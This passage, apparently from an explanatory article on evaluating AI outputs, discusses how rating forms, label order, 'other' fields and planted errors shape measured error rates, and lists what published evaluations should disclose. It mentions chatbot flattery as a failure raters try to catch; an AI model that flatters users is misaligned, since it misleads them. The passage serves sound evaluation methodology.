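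| Random order of labels | Surveys, and tweets with two labels | Whether it improves records on a long error taxonomy |
| Compulsory text with "other" | None directly | Whether it makes the category more useful or less used |

Item-by-item questions are the easiest to test, because an evaluator can try them on both replies with planted errors and sound replies. If the questions help raters catch 75% of planted flattery instead of 50%, but also lead them to flag 6% of sound replies by mistake, the evaluator can decide whether the improvement justifies the false alarms.

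Even if randomizing the order of the labels doesn't improve the records, it lets the evaluator test whether position affects ratings by comparing how often raters choose a label when it appears near the top and near the bottom. Giving each rater a different but fixed order would still let them learn where the labels are, but the evaluator could then compare only between raters and would need more of them.

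Requiring text with "other" is the riskiest of the four. The evaluator would learn what the off-list failures were, but "other" would take more work than any listed label, so raters might choose the nearest label instead. People who checked AI suggestions rejected fewer of them when they had to supply a correct value. The evaluator could require a few words with every label, so that "other" takes no extra work, or ask about "other" answers only at the end of the session.

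### What a published evaluation should disclose

Readers can judge an error rate only if they know how raters could have answered. Kern and colleagues call for better documentation of forms, and suggest that poor documentation may explain why researchers struggled to recreate two well-known image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Allen and colleagues' review likewise asks drug trials to state what kind of questions they used. A published evaluation of an AI system should include:

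- **The form:** the full instructions, every label with its definition and position, any default answers or pre-marked errors, and preferably a picture of the screen.
- **Human raters:** how many there were, how many outputs each rated, and their training and pay.
- **Language-model raters:** the model and version, the exact prompt, whether it saw outputs singly or in batches, whether it had to state its confidence, the temperature setting (which controls randomness) and the date. Reiter and colleagues recommend reporting all of these.
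- **Processing:** how many people rated each output, how the evaluator combined their answers or matched their marks, and which ratings were discarded.
- **Changes:** any label or definition that the evaluator altered after rating began, and whether raters went back over earlier outputs.
- **Off-list failures:** how often raters chose "other", and what they wrote.
- **Checks:** the results of any split-form experiment, open reading or planted errors, with listed and off-list errors reported separately.

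Most of this takes little effort to publish, because the evaluator already has it. Developers may have reason to withhold some test items or planted errors so that nobody trains a model on them, but they can still publish the labels and the catch rates.

A claim that a chatbot "makes factual errors in 8% of its replies" is much more informative with such details. A developer might add that raters used a select-all list of ten labels, that they caught 70% of planted factual errors and 20% of planted flattery, and that readers without the list found off-list failures in 6 of 300 replies. A reader could then work out that the true rate of factual errors is probably above 8%, and that at least about 2% of replies have faults the form has no label for.
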